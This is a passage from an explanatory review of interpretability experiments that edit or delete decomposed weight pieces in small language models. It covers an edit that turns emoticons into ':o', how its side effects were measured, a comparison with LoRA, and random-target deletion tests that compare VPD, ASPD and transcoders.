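Removing Mayner's groups made "her" far less likely but also damaged unrelated predictions, so we learn little about pronouns from the drop. Editing is a good test of an interpretation only if researchers state beforehand what should change and also measure whether anything else does. If a piece detects the start of an emoticon, rewriting what it does there should change the model's emoticons and little else. Goodfire tried edits for the same reason, arguing that if the pieces cleanly isolate the model's mechanisms, they should allow clean, targeted changes.

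An edit can also expose errors that reading examples would miss. The examples come from positions where a piece's causal importance is well above zero, but changing the weights has an effect wherever the piece responds to its input, including at positions nobody has examined.

### Turning emoticons into surprised faces

Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their 67-million-parameter model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o", by predicting "o" after the emoticon's first character. But ":", ";", "=" and "X" have many other uses, so a rule that applied to every colon would also put "o" into times, lists and computer code. The edit therefore has to act on the model's internal vectors, which by layer 2 also carry information about the context.

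The group turned to the six emoticon pieces in the layer 2 MLP down matrix. The web version of the paper gives their automatic labels.

| Piece | Label |
|---|---|
| 2.mlp.down:1672 | Predicts emoticon continuations after colon or equals |
| 2.mlp.down:2359 | Punctuation marks starting an emoticon |
| 2.mlp.down:2623 | Emoticon starter tokens predicting the rest of the emoticon |
| 2.mlp.down:3290 | Predicts emoticons and smiley faces |
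| 2.mlp.down:3327 | Promotes emoticon completions after colons or semicolons |
| 2.mlp.down:3382 | Predicts emoticon continuations after colon, semicolon, or equals |

They chose 2.mlp.down:2359 and don't say why they preferred it to the other five. Writing the piece as uvᵀ, they kept the read direction v and replaced the write direction u with one that favours the token "o". Let ô be the unembedding vector of "o" (the vector that the model uses to compute the token's score), scaled to length one, and let α be a number that sets the strength of the edit. The new matrix is

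W′ = W − (u + αô)vᵀ.

Subtracting uvᵀ removes the old piece, and subtracting αôvᵀ puts the new one in its place. On an input x, the new piece outputs −α(v·x)ô.

The new write direction has a minus sign because v·x is negative where this piece fires. The two negatives cancel, so the edit adds a positive multiple of ô to the residual stream, which raises the score of "o". As an earlier section explained, the sign of a piece's activations is arbitrary. If training had produced the same piece with the signs of u and v both flipped, the new write direction would have been +αô.

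To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose v·x is −2 at the start of an emoticon and α is 3, so the new piece writes 6ô. If the unembedding vector of "o" has length one, and we ignore layer 3 and the rescaling of the vector before the output, the score of "o" rises by 6. This multiplies its odds by about 400, so a probability of 1 percent becomes about 80 percent. At an ordinary colon where v·x is −0.2, the score rises by 0.6 and 1 percent becomes 1.8 percent. Where v·x is positive, the new piece makes "o" less likely.

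The edit does not change the other five emoticon pieces. If their labels are right, they still promote the usual completions, such as ")" and "(", and the new piece has to outweigh them. A larger α makes "o" more likely at emoticons, but it also magnifies every weak response elsewhere.

The paper is slightly inconsistent about the edit. Its text and formula describe replacing the write direction, but its figure captions describe adding the "o" direction to the existing one, which would leave the piece's old effect in place. With a large α, the two versions would probably behave similarly at emoticons.

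### Measuring the side effects

Bushnaq and colleagues measured success as the average probability of "o" at the tokens where the piece is active. For side effects, they used the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the edited model's, in two settings:

- The "surrounding" measure covers the 20 tokens before and the 20 tokens after a token where the piece is causally important. They computed it on 50 examples that they had kept out of training.
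- The "global" measure covers tokens from the whole dataset, leaving out those where the piece is causally important.

The surrounding measure covers mainly text that resembles the target, where an emoticon detector is most likely to make mistakes. The global measure would reveal an edit that works well in chat messages but interferes with the model's output on legal documents or code.

Side effects before and after an emoticon can have different causes. Tokens in this model can't attend to later ones, so the new signal at an emoticon can't reach the tokens before it. Any change at those earlier tokens must come from the piece responding, perhaps weakly, at them or at tokens before them. Later tokens can also receive the new signal through attention in layer 3. The surrounding measure averages the two sides, and reporting them separately would help identify the causes of the side effects.

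A larger problem is that all three measures use the piece's own causal importance or activity to decide which tokens are targets. If the piece is causally important on some colons that don't begin an emoticon, the edited model would predict "o" there, and the evaluation would count this as a success. If only the other five pieces fire on some emoticons, the edit would probably miss them, and the evaluation would not count the failure. The stated aim was to change all emoticons, but the group doesn't report what share of them changed. One could check without using the decomposition, by searching a large body of text for common emoticons and, separately, for colons in times and web addresses.

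### Comparison with fine-tuning

The group compared the edit with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune a model with less compute. LoRA leaves the original matrix fixed and trains a low-rank matrix to add to it. The hand edit also adds a low-rank matrix, −(u + αô)vᵀ. LoRA learns both the read and write directions during training, while the hand edit takes its read direction from the decomposition and its write direction from the unembedding vector of "o".

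The adapters changed the same layer 2 matrix as the hand edit. Each training example was a token where 2.mlp.down:2359 is causally important, plus the 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded a high probability of "o" after the central token and penalised any change in the predictions at the other 40. The group trained adapters on 10 or 947 examples (roughly 400 or 39,000 tokens). They varied the strength of the penalty for the adapters and the value of α for the hand edit, then compared the side effects of the two methods at the same probability of "o".

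| LoRA training examples | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects on other text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA does better | Hand edit does better |
| 947 | LoRA does better | LoRA does better |

Bushnaq and colleagues give the underlying values in a chart but not in the text. Goodfire says the edit's side effects are similarly low to those of fine-tuning, but acknowledges that a gap in performance remains.

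The split result for 10 examples makes sense because those adapters learned from text around emoticons, which is what the surrounding measure tests. Ten short windows contain very little of the variety in the whole dataset, so the penalty could hardly discourage effects on other kinds of text. The hand edit does better on the whole dataset because its read direction comes from a decomposition trained on about 13 billion tokens. Goodfire says the edit required no training, but that is true only of the last step. Training the decomposition is easier to justify if it supports many edits, but so far the group has reported only one of this kind.

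The adapters also depended on the decomposition, because the group used the piece to find the adapters' training examples. A text search would have found plenty of emoticons, but using a piece to find examples could matter much more for a behaviour that is hard to describe as a pattern in text. Bushnaq and colleagues see promise for hand edits where correctly labelled data is difficult to obtain, or where people want to be able to interpret the edit. But where labelled data is scarce, their comparison suggests using a piece to find examples and then training an adapter on them. With 947 examples, that did better than the hand edit on both measures.

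They also propose combining the two methods by restricting LoRA training to the read or write directions of chosen pieces. This could produce a write direction with fewer side effects while keeping the read direction interpretable.

### What the edit confirms

The edit to 2.mlp.down:2359 keeps the read direction, v, and discards the write direction. Its success therefore supports the claim that v picks out the start of emoticons, but doesn't test whether the original piece helped the model complete them. The edited model would have behaved in much the same way if the original piece had, for example, adjusted the spacing after an emoticon.

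Removing the piece and measuring the probability of ordinary completions such as ")" would test this second claim, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't report doing so. The effect might be small, since five similar pieces would remain.

Christensen and Smith argue that a fact edit ties a read direction to whatever write direction the editor wants, so it can work in any MLP that receives the relevant information before the output, even one the model doesn't use for the fact. Their own experiment suppressed sport facts in GPT-2 Small and added no new association, but their argument also applies to the group's edit. Someone could get a read direction without VPD by averaging the activations at emoticon colons and subtracting the average at other colons. If an edit using that direction worked as well as the group's, the experiment would give no particular reason to prefer VPD's pieces. The group's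 only baselines were LoRA adapters, so we don't know whether it would.

Goodfire concludes that the edit shows VPD "identifies real computational machinery". The evidence supports the narrower claim that VPD found a useful detector in the model without anyone specifying emoticons as a target. That result is still worthwhile, because fine-tuning requires someone to specify the target first.

A more demanding test would use the differences between the six labels. According to the labels, 1672 responds after a colon or an equals sign, and 3327 after a colon or a semicolon. Writing "o" into 1672 should therefore change "=)" but not ";)", and writing it into 3327 should do the opposite. If both edits changed all emoticons equally, the labels would be wrong about how the pieces differ, even though each edit would seem successful by itself.

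### A favourable example

Bushnaq and colleagues call the emoticon example "cherry picked". They chose it because the model seemed to have a small number of pieces devoted only to emoticons. Most behaviours may not have such a small, dedicated set. Their robust graph for closing one angle bracket contains 158 pieces, and some of the pieces they studied respond to apparently unrelated kinds of text. Rewriting 0.mlp.down:3473, for instance, could affect scientific writing as well as sentences about women.

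The researchers used the first interpretable editing method they tried, so their results may understate what is possible. A likely weakness is that layer 3 comes between the edited matrix and the output. A strong signal along ô favours "o" directly, but the attention and MLP in layer 3 also read from the residual stream and may respond to the signal in unintended ways. The researchers suggest looking for a write direction that raises the score of "o" while disturbing layer 3 as little as possible. More generally, someone editing the model could use the read directions of later pieces to predict which of them a new signal would affect.

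That would make the test of prediction much stronger. In this experiment, the group could predict which token would become more likely and roughly where, but had to measure the size of the side effects.

### Deleting pieces chosen by a procedure

Cao and colleagues tested edits without choosing a convenient behaviour first. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of one matrix in GPT-2 Small, the MLP up matrix of layer 0. They sampled a feature from the autoencoder, estimated which weight pieces affected that feature most, and deleted between 1 and 50 of those pieces from the matrix. They then ran a million tokens through the model and divided the change in the target feature by the change in the other features. They also targeted sets of up to 50 features at once, and repeated both versions for 50 choices of target.

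The table gives each result relative to deleting the same number of random pieces. A value of 1 means the chosen pieces were no more specific to the target than random ones.

| Method | One target feature | Several target features |
|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Transcoder, treated as a parameter decomposition | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| VPD | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| VPD, also trained to match the matrix's output | 0.3 | 0.1 |

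VPD did no better than random deletion here, and its scores on single matrices of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B were also below 1. The pieces with the largest effect on a feature can be no more specific to it than random ones, because they can also have large effects on other features. For example, suppose deleting a strong, frequently used piece changes the target feature by 5 units and the other features by 300 in total, while deleting a weak random piece changes them by 0.1 and 5. The strong piece affects the target 50 times as much, but its ratio of target change to other change is lower (0.017 against 0.020).

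The last row also shows that more readable pieces don't always support editing better. Training VPD to match the matrix's output made its pieces in GPT-2 Small slightly more readable but made the deletions less specific.

Besides the possibly unsuitable settings discussed earlier, this test suits VPD less well than the other methods because it measures changes in the edited matrix's output. VPD allows an unneeded piece to affect this output as long as the model's final predictions stay the same, so deleting that piece could change many features in the output without changing what the model predicts. ASPD and the transcoder, by contrast, learn to reproduce the matrix's output using a few pieces at a time. Repeating the deletions and measuring the change in next-token predictions would be fairer to VPD and closer to what most people want from an edit.

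The results of the two experiments are compatible, because a decomposition could contain a few pieces that are good for editing and still do badly when the target is arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues started with a piece that seemed to have one narrow job, while Cao and colleagues started with randomly sampled features and took the pieces that affected them most.

Vigouroux and Sharkey's removals on their two Python prompts are probably the most selective so far, measured by the model's final predictions. But they had trained the decomposition on those prompts, so they knew which behaviour they wanted to isolate before they started.
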